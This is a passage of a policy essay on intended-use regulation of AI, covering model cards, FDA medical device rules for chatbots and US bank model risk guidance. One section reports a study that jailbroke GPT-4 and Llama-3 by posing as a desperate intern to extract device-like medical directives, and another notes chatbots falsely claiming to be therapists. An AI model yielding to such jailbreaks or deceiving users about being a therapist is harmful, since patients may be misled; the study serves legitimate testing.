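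Companies earned 27 per cent of the available points on data, computing power and other inputs, 46 per cent on the model itself, and 49 per cent on its distribution and use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. IBM earned every point on inputs for its Granite 3.3 language model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM's score shows that a general-purpose model can be documented in detail, but IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to lose than its rivals by disclosing its data.

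All 13 companies published which uses they permit and prohibit. But they earned only about a quarter of the points for disclosing how people use their models, so outsiders mostly have to guess which uses are common. Usage statistics would be a reasonable substitute for a declared purpose, since a developer could then test the model for its common uses.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was sparse and had declined, while universities and non-profit organisations tested bias more broadly and rigorously. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias, but they can't find out where its training data came from or how much the training cost. In interviews, the researchers learned that developers often give these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators want them.

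### Late and missing cards

A voluntary norm doesn't specify when a card is due. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card in April. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that spring because it did not consider it a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. In July, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a card, and xAI published one in August. In each case, people could have been using the model for important decisions without a card, and the company's label for the release made no difference to the risk they took.

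Laws now set some of these deadlines. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a public report with each new frontier model. Anthropic writes in its September card that its compliance framework is meant to satisfy both laws.

A legal duty has not ended the disputes. The EU's powers to enforce the summaries took effect on 2 August 2026. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that AIAL, a research laboratory in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and believed that about 20 models still lacked one. The count was preliminary, and AIAL, as an outsider, had to judge for itself which models the duty covered. Still, 39 summaries is a considerable change, because most large developers had disclosed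 almost nothing on the subject before.

Laws may also move information out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent legislation and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on private disclosure. Regulators may learn more this way, because companies can show them trade secrets they would never publish, but an employer choosing a model or an applicant ranked by one would learn nothing from these disclosures.

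### Testing capabilities instead of declaring uses

Defenders of the long system card can argue that documentation improved when developers stopped relying on declared uses. Weapons-making might have appeared on the old form as one line under out-of-scope uses, since no developer would list it as an intended use. Anthropic tested what its model could do and concluded that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. That finding is useful to governments whatever purpose the company declares, and the company used such tests to decide which safeguards to apply.

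Some outside checking has also improved. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommended independent audits alongside it. Anthropic had outside organisations test the September model, although it ran most of the evaluations itself. It also corrects published cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later the company listed corrections to it, including figures labelled with the wrong model's name.

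But readers often have to take the results on trust. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because they depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. It also criticised Anthropic for reporting serious declines in safety under a reassuring headline. According to the analysis, the problems were common across the industry, and Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about test questions that had leaked into its training data.

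The defence is convincing for dangers that come from the model's abilities, such as help with weapons or computer intrusion, but much weaker for harm that depends on a particular use. An employer can learn almost nothing from a high mathematics score about whether the model treats applicants fairly, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to find an answer in 210 pages. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted people affected by a model to be able to use its card to seek a remedy. Developers have extended the model card to general-purpose models, but it largely no longer protects people affected by a particular use.

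The employer knows how it will use the model, so it could restore some of that protection by writing a short card for that use. The method from the toxicity scorer would transfer well. The employer could change only the names on a few hundred old CVs and check whether the ranking changes. It would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model, however, and Anthropic alone released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months of 2026.

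## Medical device rules: software regulated by its intended use

American law defines a medical device by what its maker intends it to do, so two programs that give a patient the same answer can have different legal status. A vague statement of intended use, which makes a model card less informative, can therefore keep a product out of device regulation altogether.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States and reviews many of them before they go on sale. Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) quotes the statutory definition, which covers an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, treatment or prevention. Software can meet this definition without being part of a scanner or other machine.

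### How the FDA infers intent

A kitchen thermometer and a fever thermometer both measure temperature, but only the maker of the fever thermometer intends a medical use. The label and advertising are usually the best evidence of that intent. The FDA may also consider any "other relevant source", which according to the Petrie-Flom Center includes the product's design, how the maker distributes it and what the maker knows about how customers actually use it.

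Under the FDA's 2021 revision of its regulation on intended use, an authorised device does not acquire a new intended use solely because its maker knows that doctors use it in another way. A general chatbot is not an authorised device, so it is unclear whether its developer can rely on this protection. Still, according to a legal commentary in the National Law Review, a chatbot is not intended for medical use unless its developer, or a company that builds it into a product, promotes it as a source of advice on diagnosis or treatment.

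The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly treats software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, as shown by the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. This leaves less room than the American rule to infer a purpose from how customers use the software. A company that adapts a general-purpose model to a medical task and sells it for that task is making a device, and must define, estimate and monitor its risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of these models conflict with this established approach to risk. The EU AI Act later made intended purpose central to its risk tiers as well.

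### The exemption for clinicians' software

Congress narrowed the American definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. It excluded software for hospital administration, patient records, data storage and healthy living, as well as some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians choose tests, diagnoses or treatments. The FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out four conditions, and decision-support software must meet all of them to escape regulation:

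1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so avoid relying mainly on the software.

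A program that matches a diagnosis to a published guideline and displays both can easily meet these conditions. The fourth condition is harder to meet with a language model. According to the guidance text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. A company that rents a language model can report its own tests but usually knows little about the training data. The company can make the model cite a guideline, but the citation shows only that the guideline supports the answer, not that the model used it. That may be enough for a doctor who has time to read the guideline.

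The second condition also gives a product that retrieves passages from guidelines a better claim to the exemption than a chatbot that answers from whatever it learned from the web. The FDA expects sources to be verified and reliable. In one of its examples, a report-writing tool counts as a device if it bases a diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician has no time to check it. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. But faulty suggestions also misled the doctors in the trial described under Article 22, who were not treating emergencies. The exemption may therefore assume more independent review than clinicians carry out.

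The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or their caregivers. This makes sense, since a patient is less likely than a doctor to notice a bad recommendation. But patients can consult a general chatbot that no regulator has reviewed, so they go without the protection even though they need it more than doctors do.

### Software that changes after approval

A maker normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. This rule suits a pacemaker better than a program that its maker retrains every few months. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed reviewing such changes in advance, based on the maker's description of the changes it expected to make and how it would test them. These descriptions became known as predetermined change control plans. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled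 Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first ones to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them and the FDA published guidance.

For example, the maker of a program that finds lung nodules on scans might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate, and the maker would not have to apply again to release a version that passed. If the maker also wanted the program to detect tuberculosis, it would need a new review, because that is a new use.

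Such a plan works only if the maker controls the changes. A company that builds a device on a supplier's language model has the same problem as Canadian departments, because the supplier decides when to change the model. The FDA noted in its summary for a November 2024 meeting that generative devices may query models that change often and are not themselves medical devices.

### One model, four products

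In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses people's uploaded health records to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI's announcement says the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Anthropic lets subscribers connect its chatbot Claude to laboratory results and wearable-device data, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports a similar disclaimer in Anthropic's terms. OpenAI had updated its usage policy in October 2025 to prohibit people from using its products to provide medical advice, according to Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*.

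A person with a persistent cough can still describe it to a chatbot and ask what it might be. The table shows how the American rules would probably treat four products that use the same language model to answer this question.

| Product | Purpose the maker declares | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Help with any question, but not diagnosis | Outside the device rules, as the FDA now applies them |
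| App for patients | Telling users what is causing their cough | Device |
| Tool for doctors | Listing possible causes, with the guideline for each | Exempt if it meets all four conditions |
| Tool for doctors that also reads the chest X-ray | The same list, plus findings from the image | Device |

A lawyer named Atkins made much the same distinction in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry*. He did not expect the FDA ever to regulate ChatGPT itself, because medicine isn't its intended use, but he could imagine the agency regulating a similar product sold to clinicians for diagnosis.

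People use general-purpose models for health purposes despite the disclaimers. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, finds that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. At an FDA meeting in 2025, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The share of users who have asked any health question is presumably higher. The study's figure covers only language model users, so it can't be applied to the whole population.

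### Instructions to stay within the exemption

A developer might try to solve the problem by telling the model not to act like a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must not replace the doctor's judgment. The prompt's examples of output that would break the rules were specific diagnoses and directives, especially in emergencies.

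The researchers wrote scenarios for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each one they asked for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency such as sepsis, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they tried a jailbreak, a request meant to make a model ignore its instructions, by posing as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each kind of request. They then repeated the whole test with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

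| Device-like answers | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

These are the rates for final answers. With the short prompt, Llama-3 began four of its preventive care answers with device-like advice and then replaced the text with a refusal.

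The FDA's own examples didn't change the overall rate in emergencies, but with them Llama-3 gave the intern device-like advice about twice as often. Each cell had only 25 answers, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but GPT-4's failure in every emergency is clear. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Weissman and colleagues also acknowledge that other kinds of prompts might have worked.

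Breaking the instructions was sometimes right. GPT-4 recommended naloxone for the overdose and epinephrine for the severe allergic reaction, both of which a bystander can give. A model that followed the instructions might have withheld that advice from someone who needed it within minutes. The study describes all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with the examples it selected, where Llama-3 recommends aspirin for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can be dangerous in a stroke caused by bleeding. Checking whether an answer is device-like therefore can't replace checking whether it is good.

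### What the FDA has done about generative AI

In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed how to oversee generative AI devices from development through use. At its November 2025 meeting on generative AI, experts raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support, and Agnew said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. A test based on the maker's claims is hard to apply to such chatbots, because the developer can disclaim treatment in its terms while its product offers treatment in conversation.

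On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on wellness products. It did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Software that gives a doctor one specific diagnosis or treatment still fails the third condition. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This exception does not cover emergencies.

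One of the FDA's examples is a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis, a job that suits a language model. The usual device rules apply if the tool analyses the image itself. Faruq and Deoras give several such examples, but the policy is easier to apply to a program with one task. A language model may face thousands of cases, and its maker can't show in advance that each has only one appropriate answer.

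The revised wellness policy also relaxed oversight of products that measure blood pressure, blood glucose and the like, if they meet certain criteria, the National Law Review reports. In Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said of tools that simply provide information, like ChatGPT or Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion". His remark comes close to exempting general chatbots from the device rules, but an interview doesn't bind the agency.

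It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device built on a language model. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, published by the law firm McGuireWoods in July 2026, reported that the agency had cleared a product from the company UpDoc, the first device software that uses a language model to talk to patients. In September, however, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. Perhaps the department doesn't count a product whose language model only conducts the conversation, but neither account explains the difference.

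The FDA has also given breakthrough status, which is meant to speed up development and review, to tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports. A pilot programme lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", often by sticking to administrative work.

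### The August 2026 discussion paper

In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, the FDA proposed judging the risk of generative devices by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. A tool that explains a cholesterol result would rank low on both measures, and an agent that changes insulin doses would rank high.

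Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle whether a given function is a device. For a general chatbot this is the main question, because the risk scale matters only if the device rules apply. The paper does list uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks of generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. But the FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a basis for discussion only and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

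The FDA also suggested assessing generative devices somewhat like doctors, through exams and supervision, because nobody can test every possible input and output. It asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring would help with rented models that change, provided the maker looks for errors itself instead of waiting for patients to report them.

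The FDA proposed addressing the lack of information about rented models with a confidential file that a model's developer could submit to the agency. Companies that build devices on the model could refer to the file in their applications without seeing the developer's secrets. The manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device. This is a sensible way around the single-deployer assumption, but submitting a file would be voluntary, and a developer that disclaims medical use may see little reason to do it.

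Patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds of comments by the October deadline (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part risk scale but wants the FDA not to apply it to software that doesn't meet the statutory definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health.

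### Following claims or rewarding silence

The case for the intended-use test is that people should be able to rely on what a seller promises. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, compares mental health chatbots with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps marketed as treatments for diagnosed conditions. The FDA regulates the apps as devices, and Reason argues that chatbots sold without such promises belong with wellness products. A test based on actual use would also cover far more products, since people look up symptoms in search engines and library books. A chatbot developer that had to prove its product safe for every disease might block health questions, which would hurt people who can't easily see a doctor.

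Critics reply that the test gives developers a reason to say as little as possible. Adding a disclaimer takes almost no effort, whereas a company that tests its chatbot on medical cases and advertises it for diagnosis must go through FDA review. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* says language models are entering medical use through this gap. The Petrie-Flom Center's article argues that the FDA could already close it, because a developer that knows people seek diagnoses and builds no safeguards against this has made a design choice.

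That argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI designed to work with medical records, than for an ordinary chatbot. The FDA may consider a product's design when it infers intended use. If the agency doesn't regulate such a product, its enforcement policy is at least as much the reason as the wording of the law. An ordinary chatbot has no comparable medical design. Safeguards that made it refuse every question about symptoms could also stop it from telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

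The intended-use test therefore still works for products with a declared medical purpose, but general chatbots largely fall outside it. The FDA has also stretched the clinicians' exemption by choosing not to enforce the rules against some software outside it.

Weissman and colleagues suggest authorising language models for "generalized" decision support, without tying them to particular diseases. They also mention the possibility of reviewing the company instead of each product. Either approach would drop the fixed-purpose assumption, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how best to establish safety across so broad a use. The FDA's comparison with doctors' exams has a similar difficulty, because a developer may replace the tested model within months, while the doctor who passes the exam is the one who treats patients.

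## Bank model risk guidance: SR 11-7 and its replacement

The FDA's rules depend on what a product's maker claims for it. American bank supervisors instead expect the bank using a model to check it, even if another company built it. For fifteen years the standard text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers know the guidance as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017.

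SR 11-7 aimed mainly to keep banks from harming themselves with bad or misused models, not to protect borrowers. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 American Banker commentary, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had trusted models that underestimated how many losses could occur at once.

### What counted as a model

The regulators defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could include expert judgment as long as the output was quantitative.

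A language model uses statistics, but its summary of a borrower's accounts isn't a quantitative estimate. If the bank asks it to end the summary with a risk grade from 1 to 10, the output includes a number, and the guidance's definition of a model arguably applies. Whether the guidance covers the same software could therefore depend on one line in a prompt.

In a footnote, the regulators wrote that more qualitative approaches outside their definition of a model "should also be subject to a rigorous control process", but they didn't describe that process. A bank that decided its chatbot was not a model still had a reason to control it, but could choose how.

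The guidance also relied on the fixed-purpose assumption. Banks were to begin development with "a clear statement of purpose" and, if they extended a model beyond its original scope, verify that the extension was valid. Each variation that needed its own validation went into the bank's inventory as a separate model. A bank can manage this when it extends a loan-default model from shops to restaurants, but staff may find a new use for a general assistant every day.

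### Two systems, one validation

Suppose a bank uses two systems in its small-business lending. A statistical model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A rented language model reads the loan file and drafts the analyst's credit memo, which describes the borrower and the risks for the committee that approves loans. The figures below are invented, but the steps come from the 2011 guidance. It called for validators who had not built the model and had no stake in the result.

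The validator first checks conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design makes sense. The bank fitted the default model to 40,000 past loans, of which 1,200 (3 per cent) ended in default. She checks that those loans resemble the ones the bank makes now and that there is a good reason for each variable. Then she changes one input at a time. A borrower with a 3 per cent probability of default has odds of 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. If the model multiplies the odds by 1.3 when the borrower's debt rises by ten per cent of revenue, the odds become 0.040 and the probability rises to 3.9 per cent. That increase is plausible, but a jump to 20 per cent would suggest an unstable model.

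Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. The bank logs every change to the code and compares the model's estimates with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's model. It also tracks overrides, cases where loan officers depart from the model's result. If they overrule it on 80 of 1,000 applications and their choices usually turn out better, the model probably needs revision.

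The last part is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to build the model. Suppose the model predicted an average default rate of 3 per cent for 5,000 loans the bank made later, or 150 defaults. If the loans all have the same risk and default independently, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 12, and the number of defaults should fall between 126 and 174 about 95 per cent of the time. If 190 borrowers defaulted, the validator has to find out why. The model may lack an important factor, such as interest rates. Businesses also tend to fail together in a recession, so the realistic range is wider than this formula gives.

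| Step | Default model | Credit memo drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Estimate the probability of default within a year | Clear for the bank's application, but not for the model underneath |
| Review of data and variables | 40,000 loans, 1,200 defaults, a reason for each variable | No chosen variables, and training data that the developer mostly keeps secret |
| Sensitivity analysis | More debt raises the estimate from 3.0% to 3.9% | Change one figure in the file and compare several drafts |
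| Control of changes | The bank approves and logs each one | The bank controls its prompt, but the developer may change the model |
| Benchmarking | A credit bureau's model gives 3.4% for the same borrowers | Compare the drafts with memos by experienced analysts |
| Overrides | Officers overrule 80 of 1,000 results | Count and classify the analysts' corrections |
| Back-testing | 150 defaults expected, 190 observed | No forecast to test |

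Several steps have a rough counterpart for the memo drafter. Informa Connect, a conference organiser, recommends running a language model repeatedly on a fixed set of cases and reporting the spread of results. The bank could have the drafter write ten memos for each of 200 old files and count how often a draft misstates revenue or omits a lawsuit. This test is useful for checking memos against the files, but it doesn't measure whether the memos lead to better loans.

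Back-testing has no real counterpart for loan memos drafted by a language model, because a borrower may default after an accurate memo or repay after one that left out a lawsuit. The closest substitute would be to assign loan applications at random to memos drafted by the model or by analysts, and compare defaults a year later. With 1,000 loans in each group and a default rate of about 3 per cent, a difference smaller than 1.5 percentage points could easily be chance. The bank could be reasonably sure that the model's drafts were causing more defaults only if they raised the rate by roughly half. By the time the bank had the results, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

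### Models from a supplier

The regulators had anticipated part of this problem, because banks were already buying models in 2011. They expected a bank to validate bought models by the same principles as its own and to get evidence from the supplier about each model's design, data, test results and limitations. If the supplier kept its code secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. They also expected the bank to monitor the model's results on its own customers and to have a plan in case the supplier withdrew the product.

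This version of the single-deployer assumption was more realistic than the Canadian directive's, which required obtaining a copy of the software. A bank can meet parts of the guidance for a language model by testing the model on the bank's own files. But the bank was also supposed to assess how well the development data represented its own situation. With a model that predicts loan defaults, for example, it might notice that the supplier had used loans from another region. A bank that rents a language model usually can't make that comparison, and it could learn little about how the model reads a balance sheet even from a full list of the web pages used in training.

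The guidance also covered cases where a bank could not complete the necessary validation, for instance because it lacked data. The bank was expected to document this, tell the model's users and senior managers, and add other controls. So the guidance did not automatically rule out using an unvalidated language model, even if it counted as a model.

### What banks did with Copilot

*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an opinion article from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that most banks classified Microsoft's Copilot and other generative tools as productivity tools rather than models, and deployed them without validation. Copilot is an assistant for office work that runs on OpenAI's language models. The label is reasonable when an employee uses Copilot to tidy up an email, but less so when a loan analyst uses it to draft a credit memo.

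Risk.net surveyed 13 banks and found that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default, according to its *Risk Management* page. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided whether to validate them based on the level of risk. These are the banks' own accounts, and "validation" may mean something less demanding for Copilot than for a model that predicts loan defaults. Still, two of the country's largest banks thought they could validate language models in some form.

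The disagreement is partly about what to validate. An AI head at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk manager at Citi, agrees that traditional validation is difficult. But in a March 2026 paper, he proposed that banks classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. He also wants a library of approved prompts and human review, which he considers the most important control.

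The prompt library would restore a fixed purpose by limiting what employees can ask. It suits the memo drafter, since every memo needs much the same instructions, but it would remove most of the value of a general assistant. Relying on human review is less convincing, because reviewers in the experiments described under Article 22 often followed faulty suggestions. Sharma says his recommendations draw on real tests, but he did not publish the results for confidentiality reasons.

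Examiners' actions are harder to establish because bank examinations are confidential. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, mentions complaints that banks, especially small ones, had to follow the guidance more rigidly than intended. In 2025 the OCC told community banks they did not have to validate every model annually. Neither point concerns language models. Regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). This suggests such questions were not standard before, though examiners may well have raised them at individual banks.

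### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is SR 26-2, and the OCC issued the same text with its Bulletin 2026-13. A model must now be complex as well as quantitative, and must rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. The agencies dropped mathematical theories from the list and excluded simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rest on the remaining theories.

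The replacement guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. A bank's general risk management practices should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance.

The exclusion changed less than it seems to for a tool that only writes text. The memo drafter was arguably outside the 2011 definition too, and the old footnote on qualitative approaches also left the details to the bank, although "rigorous control process" was a firmer phrase. The change is greater if the bank asks a language model to read a loan file and estimate the probability of default. Under SR 11-7 that was a model with a quantitative output, and the bank could have back-tested it against the same 5,000 loans. It is one of the few uses of a language model that the agencies' old test would have suited, but SR 26-2 excludes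 it because of its technology, while covering a statistical model that gives the same 3 per cent estimate.

The agencies also loosened the guidance for ordinary models:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | Assets of $1 billion or more, by Orrick's account | Assets above $30 billion |
| Harm that counts as model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
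| Review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model and its use |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on incentives, authority and pay | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Overrides | Banks analyse them and track the results | No specific procedure |

The $30 billion figure is a guide, and the text may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. The agencies kept the advice on suppliers, the "clear statement of purpose" and all three parts of validation.

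The regulators also wrote that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner can thus no longer object merely because a bank skipped a back-test. The examiner can still object if relying on an untested model endangers the bank, but may not discover the danger until loans have gone bad.

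The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under the general expectations for banks. Other laws also still apply, including the duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned in July, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

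### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

State regulators moved before the OCC. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, although most of the largest are national banks.

On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The name comes from a 29 September executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The OCC uses "super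 intelligence" for everything that federal law defines as artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, so the term covers even a basic tool that drafts a bank's memos.

The first of the framework's sixteen components is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may record before deployment: what the system is and isn't designed to do, who may use it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For the memo drafter, the bank could write that only credit analysts may use it, that it may read the current borrower's file but no other customer's, and that it may save a draft but not send one.

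This resembles the statement of purpose from 2011, but here the bank defines the purpose of its own application, so it doesn't matter that the developer sold a general-purpose model. The permissions also help when the purpose is vague. If an assistant has no access to the payment system, it can't transfer money, whatever an employee asks it to do. A written policy can't guarantee that unless the bank enforces it in the software.

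The OCC also takes a new approach to risk. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the authority it gives the system and the degree of human oversight, instead of by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. SR 26-2 takes nearly the opposite approach, since its definition of a model requires complexity and excludes simple rules.

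The example is persuasive for payments but less so for credit memos. A memo is an internal draft, but the committee may base a loan of several million dollars on it. Canadian officials are similarly tempted to treat a chatbot's reasons for refusing a benefit as mere drafting. The OCC's criteria can cover credit memos if the examiner looks at the loan decision as well as the document, because the framework also considers financial impact and how easily a bank can reverse a mistake.

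On validation, the OCC says only that some model risk principles may be instructive. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to a system whose answers vary and whose supplier keeps updating it. The OCC thus acknowledges the difficulties in the worked example but does not resolve them, because it does not specify what test result would be good enough.

Examiners may use the framework, but the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank that knows what an examiner may ask will probably still prepare answers. But a bank with poor answers has less to fear than before, because recent policies make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports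 that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap these policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

### Did the regulators retreat?

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* presents the exclusion as an honest admission. A bank can test a credit model before deployment because its inputs and method are fixed, but suppliers keep updating language models, and employees keep finding new uses for them. The commentary also argues that a bank may be less safe if it has to wait for approval before using AI in its defence, because criminals can use similar tools to find weaknesses in its software without validating them first.

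The critical commentary in the same newspaper agrees that SR 11-7 was a poor fit and that applying it rigidly slowed careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. It also argues that the old guidance dealt with individual models, whereas agents pass their outputs to one another and can spread an error. This criticism is only partly fair. The 2011 text told banks to consider how models interact and depend on each other, but gave them no method for doing so with a chain of agents.

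The worked example supports the view that the old test did not fit, since even a diligent bank cannot back-test a model that drafts memos. But this explains only part of the exclusion. The agencies could have kept language models that produce numerical estimates in scope and, where validation was impossible, required other controls, as the 2011 guidance already did. "Novel" was also a weak reason more than three years after ChatGPT's release, when banks had already given such assistants to large numbers of employees.

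The old test's poor fit with language models also does not explain why the agencies relaxed the rules for default models, which the test suited well. The higher asset figure, the promise not to criticise non-compliance and the shorter advice on independence all apply to conventional statistical models, so these changes would be a retreat even if language models did not exist.

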